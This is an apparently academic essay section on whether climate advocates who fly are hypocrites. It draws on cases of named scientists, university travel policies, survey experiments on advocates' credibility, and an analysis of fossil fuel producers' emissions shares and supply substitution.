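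Peter Kalmus, an atmospheric scientist in California, made a pie chart of his emissions in 2010 and found that 50,000 miles of flying accounted for three-quarters of them. By 2012 he had stopped flying. Kalmus doesn't think his own cuts matter much beside the emissions of billions of other people, so he accepts something close to the no-difference argument. He defends his choice by saying it shows people what is possible, and reports that people in his community have made significant changes after seeing his. He also says he prefers living this way, so his example is weak evidence of how much restraint we can ask of people who don't.

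Kim Cobb, who studied ancient climates at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is more like an ordinary frequent flyer. Over three years she took 29 flights for work, which emitted more than 73,000 pounds (about 33 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. At the social cost of $185 a tonne used earlier, that is about $6,100 of expected harm. Cobb resolved to fly less in 2017, on the way home from a disappointing meeting in Asia, and cut her air travel by 75% the following year. She did not stop flying altogether, partly because her husband's family lives in Italy.

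Cobb lost a professional opportunity by cutting back on flying. Borenstein reported that a major ocean science conference in San Diego had invited her to give the closing plenary talk. She asked to give it remotely and offered to do other jobs for the conference from Atlanta, but the organisers withdrew the invitation. One of them said the speaker had to be there in person to get the "vibe" of the meeting.

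### Scientists and campaigners who kept flying

Jonathan Foley, who then ran Project Drawdown, an organisation that studies climate solutions, limited his flights but refused to stop flying. He said he had to meet donors in person to keep the organisation going, and called the shaming of people who fly "the climate movement eating its own." His defence is stronger than the claim that one flight makes no difference, because it compares the effects of flying with what the organisation could do without flying. But it applies only to flights that raise money a video call would not. Foley also has an interest in believing this defence, because his organisation benefits.

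Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, was flying about once a month in 2019, often to speak to evangelical Christians who doubted climate change. She said that more people came to hear her in person than would watch a remote lecture, and that she learned from talking to them. She also combined engagements, once giving 30 talks in Alaska in five days. By 2025, about 90% of her talks were virtual. In *How a climate scientist deals with ‘travel guilt’*, Nunn (2025) asked her whether it was hypocritical for someone worried about the climate to fly. Hayhoe answered that the system makes it hard for people to cut their emissions as much as they would like. That is a reason to blame them less for flying, but it does not quite settle whether they are hypocrites, which depends on what they say about flying.

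Hayhoe and others have also pointed out that aviation causes only about 3% of the world's carbon emissions. This is a poor defence for a frequent flyer. The figure is low mainly because most people fly very little, and Nunn cites an estimate that about 1% of the world's population causes half the emissions from commercial flights. Flying made up 75% of Kalmus's own emissions before he stopped.

In Scientific American's *Should Climate Scientists Fly?*, the oceanographer Sarah Myhre objects to the whole discussion. She thinks people who question climate scientists about their flights are scapegoating them, because accusing oil companies and political leaders takes more courage. Nobody asks cancer doctors whether they have ever smoked, she argues, so it is unfair to demand climate scientists' flight records. Her comparison is a good reply to people who use a scientist's flights to cast doubt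 on the science, but a weaker one to people who want to know whether a campaigner is sincere. Myhre herself says that scientists need the courage to fly less as well as to confront the powerful.

The case for flying is strongest when the work has to be done on site. Cobb studies corals in the Pacific, and the samples have to be collected there. International climate summits are harder to judge. A delegate who has to bargain privately with other governments may need to be in the building, but many attendees go to give talks or attend events. The same person can have a good reason for one trip and not for the next, so whether someone flies at all is a crude measure of their seriousness.

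### When an employer sets the rule

Cobb's lost invitation shows how much a scientist's choices depend on institutions, as does the dismissal of the economist Gianluca Grimalda in October 2023. He had travelled by land and sea from Europe to Papua New Guinea for fieldwork, with the approval of his employer, the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. He missed the agreed return date after delays that he attributed to visa problems, security threats and volcanic activity, and the institute dismissed him when he refused its order to fly back. Clark (2024) reported in *‘Slow traveling’ climate researcher loses bid to regain job* that a German judge ruled he had no right to spend ten weeks travelling home.

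Grimalda appealed and reached a settlement with his employer that included a severance payment, €75,000 of which he planned to donate to climate and environmental causes. *This Italian climate researcher was fired for refusing to fly* (Frost, 2025) reports that Grimalda believes the judge implicitly accepted that an employer cannot dismiss someone for refusing to fly. A settlement does not establish that, and his own lawyer called for new legislation. The case does counter one suspicion behind the hypocrisy charge, that climate researchers never give up anything that matters to them.

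Some universities now make part of the decision for their staff:

- The University of Liège in Belgium adopted a travel policy in 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its staff flew more than 19.7 million kilometres in 2024, and the resulting 4,088 tonnes of carbon dioxide made up nearly 5% of the university's footprint, according to ULiège's *Environmental policy for international travel*.
- The University of Greenwich plans to offset its flights from the 2026/27 academic year, but University of Greenwich's *Aviation carbon plan* leaves out flights to recruit students from overseas.
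- The University of Oxford bans domestic flights and flights to Paris and Brussels, with some exceptions, and charges departments £30 a tonne for the rest. This is less than a quarter of the $185 estimate of the social cost.
- Radboud University in the Netherlands decided to stop staff from flying where the train takes less than seven hours, unless they have a compelling reason, as Vox's *New flying policy to take effect this year* reported.

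The University of Reading ruled out flights to places in western Europe within eight hours of London by train and gave each school a carbon budget, as described in its *Why travel is the next step on our decarbonisation journey* (2023). Emissions from trips to mainland Europe later fell by 70%, according to *University’s green travel initiative wins award*. It is hard to know how much of this the policy caused without a comparable university that had no budgets.

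A rule like Reading's puts everyone under the same limit, so nobody has to choose between flying less and keeping up with colleagues. Johnson's objection to holding back alone therefore does not apply within the university, though it still holds for competition with other universities. The rule also makes hypocrisy easier to identify, because staff who publicly support the limit but secretly evade it are breaking a rule they have endorsed.

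### Pretending to a virtue

Beck describes hypocrisy as pretending to have a virtue that one lacks. A hypocrite must have endorsed some norm, fall short of it, and present themselves as living up to it. People often use the word for any gap between words and actions, but Beck thinks this is too broad because it would include people who sincerely try to keep a resolution and fail.

Suppose someone who usually drives posts a photo of themselves on a bicycle. Beck sees no hypocrisy if they just like the photo, but if they want people to think they cycle everywhere, they are being hypocritical, even though they have said nothing false. Hypocrites can also fool themselves. The driver may want to look environmentally responsible and avoid thinking about how much they drive.

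Blaming, advising or praising other people can also involve this pretence. Someone who criticises a neighbour for flying usually implies that they themselves do better, but they can cancel the implication by admitting that they don't. Beck gives the example of doctors who tell patients to stop smoking and admit that they smoke too. Their advice is still good, and nobody would be better off if they withheld it.

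On Beck's account, an advocate who is open about flying is not a hypocrite. Hayhoe tells interviewers how often she travels and why, so the charge against her fails. McKibben is not a hypocrite either, unless he had promised never to use a plastic bag. Gore's case is less clear, because his film asked individuals to change how they live. Whether he was a hypocrite in 2007 depends on whether he also gave the impression that his household was frugal, which cannot be determined from his electricity bill.

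Advocates who fly can also criticise governments without hypocrisy. Blame is hypocritical when people exempt themselves from a principle they apply to others, but a citizen who condemns a government for subsidising oil does not claim to be exempt from a rule against subsidising oil. Governments have different responsibilities because they have far more power and nobody can decarbonise an economy without them. Gore could therefore consistently tell Borenstein that changing laws is far more important than changing light bulbs.

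Beck is especially critical of fossil fuel lobbyists and their allies who use the charge of hypocrisy to discredit advocates and to present climate change as a matter of personal shopping choices. But he accepts that people can correctly identify hypocrisy without sharing the norm that the hypocrite breaks. For example, someone who supports abortion rights can point out that an anti-abortion campaigner has had an abortion. A lobbyist's bad motives therefore do not make the accusation false, though they are a reason to check it carefully and to ask what it distracts from.

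### Why candour is not enough

An advocate who wants to escape the charge could simply lower their standards. Beck sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. It would be hypocritical to claim that using less fossil fuel personally matters while continuing to use a lot.
2. We do not want to be hypocrites.
3. So we should stop claiming that it matters.

Lowering their standards would make people consistent, but only by making them care less. Beck rejects this because he thinks people have some personal responsibility for the climate. The policies governments need to adopt would change how people live anyway, and consumers can sometimes push for change when special interests are blocking reform. People who lower their standards may also become complacent and overestimate how much they already do, which is no improvement even if they avoid hypocrisy by keeping it to themselves.

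Beck's objection does not apply to everyone who denies a personal duty to emit less. Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong hold that view because of independent arguments, not to avoid embarrassment. If those arguments succeed, the standard was too high to begin with. Beck shows that wanting to escape a charge of hypocrisy is not itself a reason to think a duty does not exist.

A better way to avoid hypocrisy is to keep the standard and admit to falling short of it. But admitting a failure doesn't make up for it, and Beck uses the idea of environmental integrity to explain what is missing. Environmental integrity is a stable disposition to minimise environmental harm where that is reasonably possible and does not conflict with other moral requirements. People who have it are truthful with themselves and others about their responsibilities and their record, and are committed to acting on those responsibilities,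 including by working with others to change institutions. Hourdequin's account of integrity also connects private conduct with political commitments, but Beck puts more weight on honesty and treats integrity as a matter of degree.

A celebrity who cheerfully admits to flying everywhere by private jet therefore avoids hypocrisy but still lacks some integrity. Foley may not lack integrity, because if meeting donors is the only way to keep a useful organisation going, avoiding the flight is not reasonably possible in Beck's sense. The definition depends heavily on what counts as "reasonably" possible, and Beck deliberately allows people to disagree about how much each person should do. It also presupposes that flights do environmental harm. Someone who accepts the no-difference argument can say that there was no harm to minimise, so this part of Beck's verdict depends on the case for expected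 harm or for some other personal duty.

Climate advocates who fly are probably more likely to deceive themselves than to lie to others. A scientist can be candid about taking ten flights a year and still be wrong that all ten were necessary. Anderson's imagined drive to Venice is a useful test. If a scientist would not make the trip by a slow and uncomfortable route, they should doubt that it is essential, although a trip can be worth a day of travel without being worth a week.

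Beck also thinks some hypocrisy is much less serious than the rest. An activist who hides having once broken a voluntary pledge not to fly on holiday does less wrong than a politician whose campaign secretly takes fossil fuel money. The pretence matters to the extent that it keeps the person from becoming more honest and doing more. Someone who exaggerates a little while actually changing how they live is in a better position than someone who exaggerates to avoid changing.

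### Governments and companies

Organisations can be hypocrites in their own right if they have ways of making decisions as a group. Suppose a university advertised that all its flights were carbon neutral without mentioning that it had excluded flights to recruit students. On Beck's account, the university would be pretending to have a virtue, even if most of its staff did not know about the policy. Publishing the exception would avoid the pretence, but people could still ask whether it was justified.

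Beck is more lenient towards organisations in one respect. A large government or company changes slowly, and one department may announce a goal before another has begun to act on it, so some mismatch between words and actions is likely even when the organisation is sincerely trying to change. Observers have to look at its actions over several years to distinguish this from greenwashing (making a business or policy look greener than it is). Beck cites a 2022 study of Chevron, ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, which found that none was moving towards clean energy despite their increasingly green language.

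Beck is much stricter with governments than with private citizens about disowning responsibility for climate change. A citizen who calls climate change mainly a political problem is right, even if the citizen still has some personal duties, but a government that said the same would be describing a problem that is its own job to address. A government could avoid hypocrisy by denying any responsibility to cut emissions and then not cutting them, but Beck considers this unacceptable. Short election cycles and inaction by other countries put real pressure on governments, but they do not remove the responsibility.

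Beck says less about exactly what companies owe. He holds that critics can fairly judge them by standards specific to corporations, and he condemns companies that do less than their fair share or obstruct decarbonisation. By those standards, a company that openly says its product is dangerous, and that it will keep selling it until the law changes, must still show that continuing to sell is compatible with its responsibilities, even though it is not pretending.

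## How an advocate's own emissions affect the audience

Anderson, Hourdequin and Hedberg all expect climate advocates to be more convincing if they visibly limit their own emissions. Since 2016, researchers have tested this, mostly by describing an imaginary advocate to people online and varying how much energy the advocate uses.

An advocate's own emissions could make people trust the advocate less, become less willing to cut their own emissions, or become less willing to support climate laws and taxes. A scientist who urges everyone to fly less has reason to worry about all three effects. A scientist who only wants governments to tax aviation has reason to worry about support for the tax, and lost trust matters only if it reduces that support.

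### A scientist with a large house

In Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect*, Shahzeen Attari of Indiana University recalls that someone at one of her seminars asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown there. In 2016, she, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys that tested how Americans react to such inconsistency. The surveys had about 3,000 participants according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), and almost 5,000 according to Grist's *People don’t trust hypocritical climate scientists, study finds*.

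Participants read about a leading climate researcher who gave a talk advising people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. Each participant then read one of 18 randomly assigned descriptions of the researcher's own habits. In one, the researcher had a large home, high energy bills and no efficient appliances, while in another the researcher had a modest home and had invested in efficient appliances. Other descriptions said that the researcher flew all over the world to give lectures, or rarely flew.

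Participants then rated six statements, such as that the researcher's advocacy was sincere, and the team combined the ratings into a credibility score from −1 to +1. In the versions where an audience member asked about home energy, the frugal researcher scored 0.55 on average and the wasteful one 0.00 (Attari, Krantz and Weber 2019, *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*). Part of this gap is built into the scale, because one of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour matched their advice. A careful reader of the description would disagree with that statement about the wasteful researcher, whether or not they trusted the advice.

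The share of participants who said they intended to save energy at home rose from under 30% among those who found the researcher least credible to nearly 90% among those who found the researcher most credible. This range exaggerates the effect of the researcher's own home energy use, because some participants would trust any climate researcher more than others would. That effect can be estimated roughly from the 2019 paper, which repeated the experiment. In that paper's statistical model, the share rises from 32% at the lowest possible credibility score to 92% at the highest. The share is about 72% at the wasteful researcher's average score and about 84% at the frugal researcher's. If credibility does drive intentions, a wasteful home therefore reduced the share by about 12 percentage points compared with a frugal one.

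Flying did less damage than home energy use, even though it usually makes up more of a researcher's footprint. Attari suggests in Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* that people excuse flights because they know researchers often have to travel for work. In the focus groups in *Leading by example with low-carbon behaviours* (2024), a briefing from the British climate research centre CAST, people strongly disliked leaders who took helicopters or private jets to climate meetings when practical low-carbon alternatives existed, which fits this explanation. If audiences mainly mind emissions that look avoidable, the group that attacked Al Gore over his gas and electricity bills chose a more damaging target than his flights.

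Participants thought better of a researcher who bought carbon offsets, but the offsets only partly restored the credibility the researcher had lost by emitting. This would be true even if offsetting cancelled the harm of an emission, as Broome once claimed.

The penalty also depends on what people believe about an advocate, and those beliefs may be false. Shortly after the 2016 study appeared, the climate contrarian Anthony Watts published what he said were aerial photographs of six climate scientists' homes and accused the scientists of hypocrisy because the photographs showed no solar panels on the roofs. Three of the scientists replied that they did have panels.

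### From saving energy to supporting a carbon tax

The 2016 surveys measured trust and private intentions. In May 2017, Attari and her colleagues added a measure of support for public policy, in a study of 3,646 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The imaginary researcher gave similar advice about personal habits and then recommended one of six policies: regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, taxing it, building nuclear power stations, stabilising the population, investing in renewable energy or improving public transport. As before, the researcher had either a frugal or a wasteful home.

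The wasteful home reduced average credibility from 0.51 to 0.07, a drop of 22% of the scale's length, but it had a much smaller effect on support for the policies. Support for five of them fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or about 5% of its length, which is equivalent to one participant in five moving down one step. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance.

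Attari and colleagues call the effect on policy support substantial. The drop of about 0.2 points is a better guide to what an advocate's conduct does than their figures linking credibility to support, which make the effect look larger. Of the 34 participants who gave the researcher proposing a carbon tax a credibility score below −0.5, 26 opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who gave a score above 0.75 supported it. But the experiment did not randomly assign people to find the researcher credible. Someone who hates carbon taxes may distrust anyone who proposes one, especially since participants gave their opinion of the policy before they rated the researcher. Researchers who recommended nuclear power or population measures received slightly lower credibility scores than those who recommended other policies, regardless of their homes, which suggests that opinions of the policy affected the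 ratings.

The effect may be smaller still for a scientist who flies and campaigns for a tax. The experiment varied only the researcher's home energy use, which the team chose partly because it had produced the largest effects in 2016. More importantly, every version of the researcher told the audience to fly less and save energy at home before recommending a policy, so the one who wasted energy at home was ignoring their own advice. No participant read about a researcher who asked only for a tax, so the experiment did not measure how much support such a researcher would lose.

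The participants were also unrepresentative of Americans. About 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, only 14% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative, and most had at least some college education. This matters less when comparing the two versions of the researcher than when estimating how many Americans support a carbon tax, but more conservative audiences might respond differently.

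### How much an advocate has to change

Attari has had second thoughts about simply advising climate experts to use less energy. In her Behavioral Scientist essay, she points out that people have competing goals and could always give up more. She says that refusing to fly would probably harm her career, and that never visiting distant friends and family would make her less happy.

Advocates may be able to regain credibility by changing only part of their behavior. In a second experiment in the 2019 paper, 1,772 participants read about a researcher who had not changed a high-carbon habit, had partly changed it, or had changed it completely. In the partial-change versions, the researcher either still took two flights a year to give talks or had installed efficient light bulbs and adjusted the thermostat at home. Both partial and complete change raised credibility to about the level of researchers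 with low footprints in the 2016 study, and participants' intentions to save energy also recovered.

The comparison between reformed and unreformed researchers is reliable because the team randomly assigned participants to the two conditions. The comparison with researchers who had always been frugal is weaker because it uses a different group of people from the earlier study. The experiment also did not measure policy support, so it is unclear whether reform restores it. New light bulbs save little energy, so an advocate could regain an audience's trust without reducing emissions much.

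An advocate might also put people off by changing their own lifestyle too much. Psychologists call the tendency to dislike people whose good behaviour makes one's own look bad "do-gooder derogation". Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested for it among 2,362 participants on Mechanical Turk, but excluded 158 of them who probably lived outside the United States. Participants read about Katherine Branner, who was either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour they met on the way home. Branner encouraged them to sign up for renewable electricity that would cost about 10% more, and mentioned her own lifestyle.

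The unsustainable Branner ate a lot of meat, made no effort to fly less and had an exceptionally inefficient home. The somewhat sustainable Branner had an average home, ate less meat than before and avoided flying when she could. The highly sustainable Branner never flew, ate no meat or cheese and had one of the most efficient homes in the country. The table shows her average credibility, from −1 to +1, and participants' interest in looking into the electricity programme, from 1 to 5.

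| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility as expert | Credibility as neighbour | Interest after expert's advice | Interest after neighbour's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Living very sustainably brought no advantage over living somewhat sustainably. Participants were slightly less interested in the programme after hearing from the greenest Branner, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence that people resent very green advocates, but better evidence that going beyond moderate changes does not make an advocate more persuasive.

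The unsustainable Branner had also not signed up for the electricity she was recommending, while the other two had, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a high-carbon lifestyle from the effect of not following one's own recommendation. Not following it can also matter outside surveys. Sparkman and Attari cite a 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues, in which volunteers who encouraged residents to install solar panels recruited more people if they had panels themselves. Unlike the survey experiments, this study provides evidence about real purchases, although volunteers who buy panels may also be more enthusiastic recruiters.

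An unsustainable lifestyle reduced interest by about half a point when Branner was an expert, but by less than 0.2 points when she was a neighbour. People seem to hold experts, including climate scientists, to a higher standard.

### Politicians and celebrities in Britain

The largest British test found a strong effect on trust, a small effect on private behaviour and no clear effect on policy support. In *Leading by example from high-status individuals*, Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon (2024) surveyed 1,267 people chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

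Participants imagined watching an interview with a politician they might vote for or a celebrity they admired. This leader called for new technology, international agreements and changes in behaviour, such as flying less and eating less meat. When the interviewer asked whether they had made these changes themselves, the leader said either that they had done so for two years or that they had not yet. A fifth of participants instead read a report making the same points without any leader.

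Participants found leaders who had changed their own habits far more trustworthy, competent and committed than leaders who had not. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the concern about climate change of leaders who had changed at 2.20 on average, compared with −0.09 for those who had not. Participants also became more likely to vote for the politician who had changed, and less likely to vote for the one who had not. There was no sign of do-gooder derogation, and participants were more likely to feel preached at by leaders who had not followed their own advice. Westlake and colleagues suggest that the leaders who had changed avoided resentment partly by mentioning their habits only when asked, and partly by acknowledging that not everyone could do the same.

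The effect on participants' own willingness to change was much smaller. On the same −3 to +3 scale, willingness averaged 1.35 among those who read about a leader who had changed, 1.14 among those who read about one who had not, and 1.41 among those who read the report without a leader. A leader's good example therefore added nothing to the effect of the report alone, while a bad example reduced it. This is some evidence against Hourdequin's hope that visible restraint will encourage others to cooperate, although reading one imaginary interview is very different from watching a friend or colleague for years. Participants expected a larger effect, since 53% agreed that they would be more willing to change if politicians, business leaders and celebrities went first.

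The researchers measured policy support by asking about government investment in new technology and strong international agreements to cut emissions. Support was slightly higher when the leader had changed, at 1.44 compared with 1.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. Relative to how much people's answers varied, it was about half the size of the effect on most policies in the 2019 American experiment. The two results may still be compatible. Attari and colleagues also found almost no effect for renewable energy, which nearly everyone already liked, and investment in new technology is similarly easy to support. An advocate's conduct may matter more for policies that impose visible costs, such as a carbon tax, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

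None of these experiments asked people to judge a company, though Westlake and colleagues recommend that future research include business leaders. It is hard to guess how people would react. They might judge a company more harshly than a scientist because the company profits from what it warns about, or more leniently because they expect companies to put profit first. The difference between experts and neighbours in Sparkman and Attari's study shows that the size of the penalty can depend heavily on who is speaking.

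### Blame for preaching and blame for emitting

People who distrust a scientist with a wasteful home may object to the inconsistency or simply to the waste. Attari's experiments cannot show which, because all the researchers in them gave the same advice. Niella, Navajas and Deroy compared people who did the same damage, only some of whom had spoken out against it (*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, 2025). In one story, Sofia drives to work every day, and some participants also read that she had been telling her co-workers to switch to bicycles.

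Across two experiments with 962 Americans, participants judged the same behaviour more harshly when the person had preached against it. In the second experiment, which used social media posts about politicians, this effect was smaller among participants who strongly supported climate policies and when the politician belonged to the participant's own political side. So people who already oppose climate policy are the most likely to be outraged by an advocate's hypocrisy.

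Despite this outrage, reading about hypocrisy, rather than the same harm without it, had no significant effect on how much participants gave to an environmental charity. They divided an imaginary $100 between that charity, a group that disputes the dangers of climate change, and a neutral charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Niella and colleagues think accusations of hypocrisy may still strengthen opposition to climate policy, but they did not test whether the posts changed policy support, which they measured only to compare groups of participants.

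### Trust, shared sacrifice and binding rules

Trust could still affect binding rules indirectly. If voters prefer politicians who follow their own advice, those politicians are more likely to gain the power to pass climate laws. This doesn't apply to scientists who aren't running for office. Surveys also find that people who trust climate scientists more tend to support climate policies more, but this may be partly because people who like the policies are more inclined to trust the scientists.

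A large American experiment could help settle which explanation is right. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) is the plan for it, published in April before the team had collected any data. The team would randomly assign people to read or discuss material meant to increase trust, then measure outcomes including support for climate policies. A week later, they would test whether the effects of the most successful approaches had lasted, which the experiments on advocates' footprints did not do. However, none of the 20 approaches concerns how scientists live or travel.

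Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* describes experiments in France that paired burdensome measures, such as a carbon tax or a lower motorway speed limit, with symbolic ones, such as making government officials travel by train or restricting private jets. People were more willing to support the burdensome measures when the two came together, even though the symbolic ones would do little to reduce emissions. One experiment, on a motorway limit of 110 km/h, had more than 2,600 participants.

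These experiments varied the policy, not the advocate's behaviour. The officials would take the train because a rule required it, whereas Attari's frugal researcher saved energy voluntarily. Participants may have cared mainly about whether powerful people would share the burden once the rules applied. If so, an advocate who flies a lot might gain more support by proposing rules that clearly restrict frequent flyers than by giving up flights beforehand. No experiment has compared the two approaches.

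Even if public opinion does change, legislators may not pass a law. Attari and colleagues cite research by Adam Levine and Reuben Kline that found legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. An advocate's flights might therefore matter most if they discourage other activists. Niella's results suggest that committed supporters are relatively forgiving, although the 2016 study found that a large footprint reduced a researcher's credibility even among people who considered climate change important.

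## What makes a fossil fuel producer different from a traveller

Philosophers who deny that small emitters do wrong usually make an exception for enormous ones, and companies that extract coal, oil and gas are the obvious candidates. The fuel that Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, produced in 2024 led to 1.65 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about as much as 1.4 million average Americans emit in their lifetimes, at 1,200 tonnes each. Yet producers often defend themselves much as travellers do, by saying that customers would buy the same fuel from someone else and that stopping on their own would achieve nothing.

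### Counting emissions by producer

Governments usually count emissions by country. In 2013 Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute, an American research group, released a database called Carbon Majors that counts them by company instead. InfluenceMap, a British think tank, now updates it every year. Its *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes more than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 38 five years earlier. The table gives the shares of some well-known producers.

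| Producer | Main owner | Share of world emissions in 2024 | Share since 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | State | 4.28% | 3.66% |
| Coal India | State | 3.92% | 1.71% |
| CHN Energy (China) | State | 3.91% | 1.23% |
| Gazprom (Russia) | State | 2.76% | 2.33% |
| ExxonMobil | Investors | 1.58% | 2.79% |
| Chevron | Investors | 1.33% | 3.08% |
| Shell | Investors | 0.97% | 2.02% |
| BP | Investors | 0.80% | 2.13% |
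| RWE (Germany) | Investors | 0.14% | 0.37% |

The five largest investor-owned companies together produced 5.5% of the 2024 total, and the five largest state-owned ones produced 18%. Western oil companies therefore matter more in arguments about who should pay for past damage than in those about what restraint could achieve now. The total has barely changed since 2024. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for this year, so 1% of the world's emissions is still about 380 million tonnes.

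To calculate each share, researchers multiply the amount of fuel that a company reports extracting by the carbon dioxide that each unit releases. Carbon Majors' *Methodology* uses 371.4 kilograms for a barrel of oil, after a deduction for oil that ends up in products such as plastics. A company that pumps a million barrels a day is thus responsible for about 136 million tonnes a year. The researchers then add the company's emissions from flaring, venting, methane leaks and its own fuel use, although the shares leave out the methane. According to Carbon Majors, about 88% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel. The database leaves out fuel that a company buys from another producer and resells, so that the same barrel isn't counted twice.

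Because the shares follow ownership, a company can reduce its share without reducing anyone's emissions. If Shell sells an oil field, the field's later production disappears from Shell's figures, even if the buyer pumps just as much. In 2024, 54 investor-owned companies lowered their emissions and 39 raised them. Among state-owned companies, 29 lowered theirs and 38 raised them. World emissions from fossil fuels rose by 1.3%. The investor-owned companies' record is encouraging only if other producers did not take over the production they gave up.

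### Fuel that customers burn

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, objected that counting customers' emissions against the company was "like holding McDonald's responsible for the weight of its customers", according to illuminem's *Exxon-backed coalition sets out goals to fix carbon accounting*. But eating too many burgers mostly harms the people who chose to eat them, while most people harmed by climate change had no say in whether someone else bought petrol.

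Producers also say they cannot control how people use their products, which The Conversation's *Making fossil fuel companies accountable for their products emissions* calls evasive. ExxonMobil cannot decide whether a particular customer drives, but it knows that customers will burn nearly all the fuel it sells. By its own count, customers' use of its oil and gas released the equivalent of 540 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022, more than the United Kingdom emitted. NewClimate Institute's *Why scope 3 emissions accounting matters* argues that these emissions follow directly from the company's decisions to produce and to keep expanding. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations and scope 2 from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, including customers' use of its products.

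A better objection is that this method counts the same tonne twice, once for ExxonMobil and once for the driver. Woods's coalition supports a ledger that would count each tonne only once. Such a ledger is useful for dividing up a bill, because the shares must add up to 100%. *Time to pay the piper* (2023), by Marco Grasso and Heede, estimates what oil, gas and coal companies owe for climate damage. It assigns a third of the responsibility to producers, a third to the people and firms that burn the fuel, and a third to governments, though nothing in climate science supports equal thirds over some other division.

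Duties to prevent harm do not have to add up in this way. If a shopkeeper sells petrol to an arsonist, and either of them could have prevented the fire, each could have prevented all of it. Similarly, a driver and a fuel producer can both have a reason to cut the same tonne of emissions. Governments also choose whom to regulate partly for convenience. Under the European Union's second emissions trading system, fuel suppliers will have to buy the permits for road transport and buildings, and The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) noted that suppliers will pass the price on to those who burn the fuel.

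### How much withheld fuel stays unused

Whether a producer could prevent those emissions depends on substitution, the extent to which other suppliers would replace the fuel it withholds. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, relied on substitution when he said that "a court ruling would not reduce overall customer demand" for petrol, diesel and gas (*Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

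Economists estimate substitution from two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand measures how much less people buy when the price rises by 1%, and we can call its size d. The elasticity of rivals' supply, s, measures how much more other producers sell when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a company withholds 1% of the world's oil. The steps are as follows:

1. Oil becomes scarcer, so its price rises by some percentage, x.
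2. Buyers use d × x per cent less oil, and rivals produce s × x per cent more.
3. The price stops rising when these two responses cover the missing 1%, so (s + d) × x = 1 and x = 1/(s + d).
4. Total consumption has then fallen by d × x = d/(s + d) per cent.

The share of each withheld barrel that stays unused is therefore d/(s + d). If d is 0.3 and s is 0.6, the price rises by about 1.1%, rivals replace two-thirds of the withheld oil, and the other third stays unused. The result depends heavily on how easily rivals can increase production.

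| Elasticity of rivals' supply (s), with d = 0.3 | Share of withheld oil that stays unused |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

A producer's restraint is completely futile only if rivals can supply any amount without a higher price, as in the last row, or if buyers ignore the price. Neither is realistic for oil over the long run, because new wells usually cost more than the ones already running, and people eventually respond to expensive petrol by driving less or buying different cars.

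In *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014), Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute studied a proposed pipeline from the Canadian oil sands to the United States. They estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. The US State Department had not counted this effect, and its highest estimate of the pipeline's emissions was about a quarter of theirs. In a 2018 study, Erickson and Lazarus estimated that ending new leases for coal and oil on US federal land and in federal waters would cut world emissions by about 280 million tonnes a year by 2030, even after other sources replaced some of the lost supply.

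These figures come from models rather than from observing what happened after a producer stopped. The models are also less reliable when governments coordinate supply. Large exporting countries would replace every missing barrel if they raised output to hold the price steady, but none if they kept to fixed quotas, in which case only producers outside the quotas could respond. Withholding oil also does less good if people burn coal instead, and more if the oil was unusually dirty to extract.

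When someone stops buying oil, its price falls very slightly, which encourages other people to buy more and producers to pump less. World consumption then falls by s/(s + d) of each barrel saved, which is two-thirds with the same elasticities as before. A traveller who saves a barrel therefore reduces consumption by twice as much as a producer who withholds one. Johnson's claim that one person's cut gives nobody else an incentive to emit more is wrong, at least for fuels that people buy on a world market.

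So producers are at least as replaceable as travellers, and differ from them mainly in scale. At the social cost of carbon used earlier, $185 a tonne, a traveller who avoids burning enough jet fuel to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents about $120 of expected harm after substitution. ExxonMobil's share of emissions in 2024 was about 610 million tonnes. If the company stopped producing and this prevented a third of those emissions, the harm prevented would be worth about $38 billion for each year of lost production. That figure assumes that substitution works the same way for gas as for oil, and it leaves out what buyers would lose by paying more or going without. The puzzle about whether a single flight crosses a threshold doesn't arise at this scale, because hundreds of millions of tonnes are certain to change the climate by some amount.

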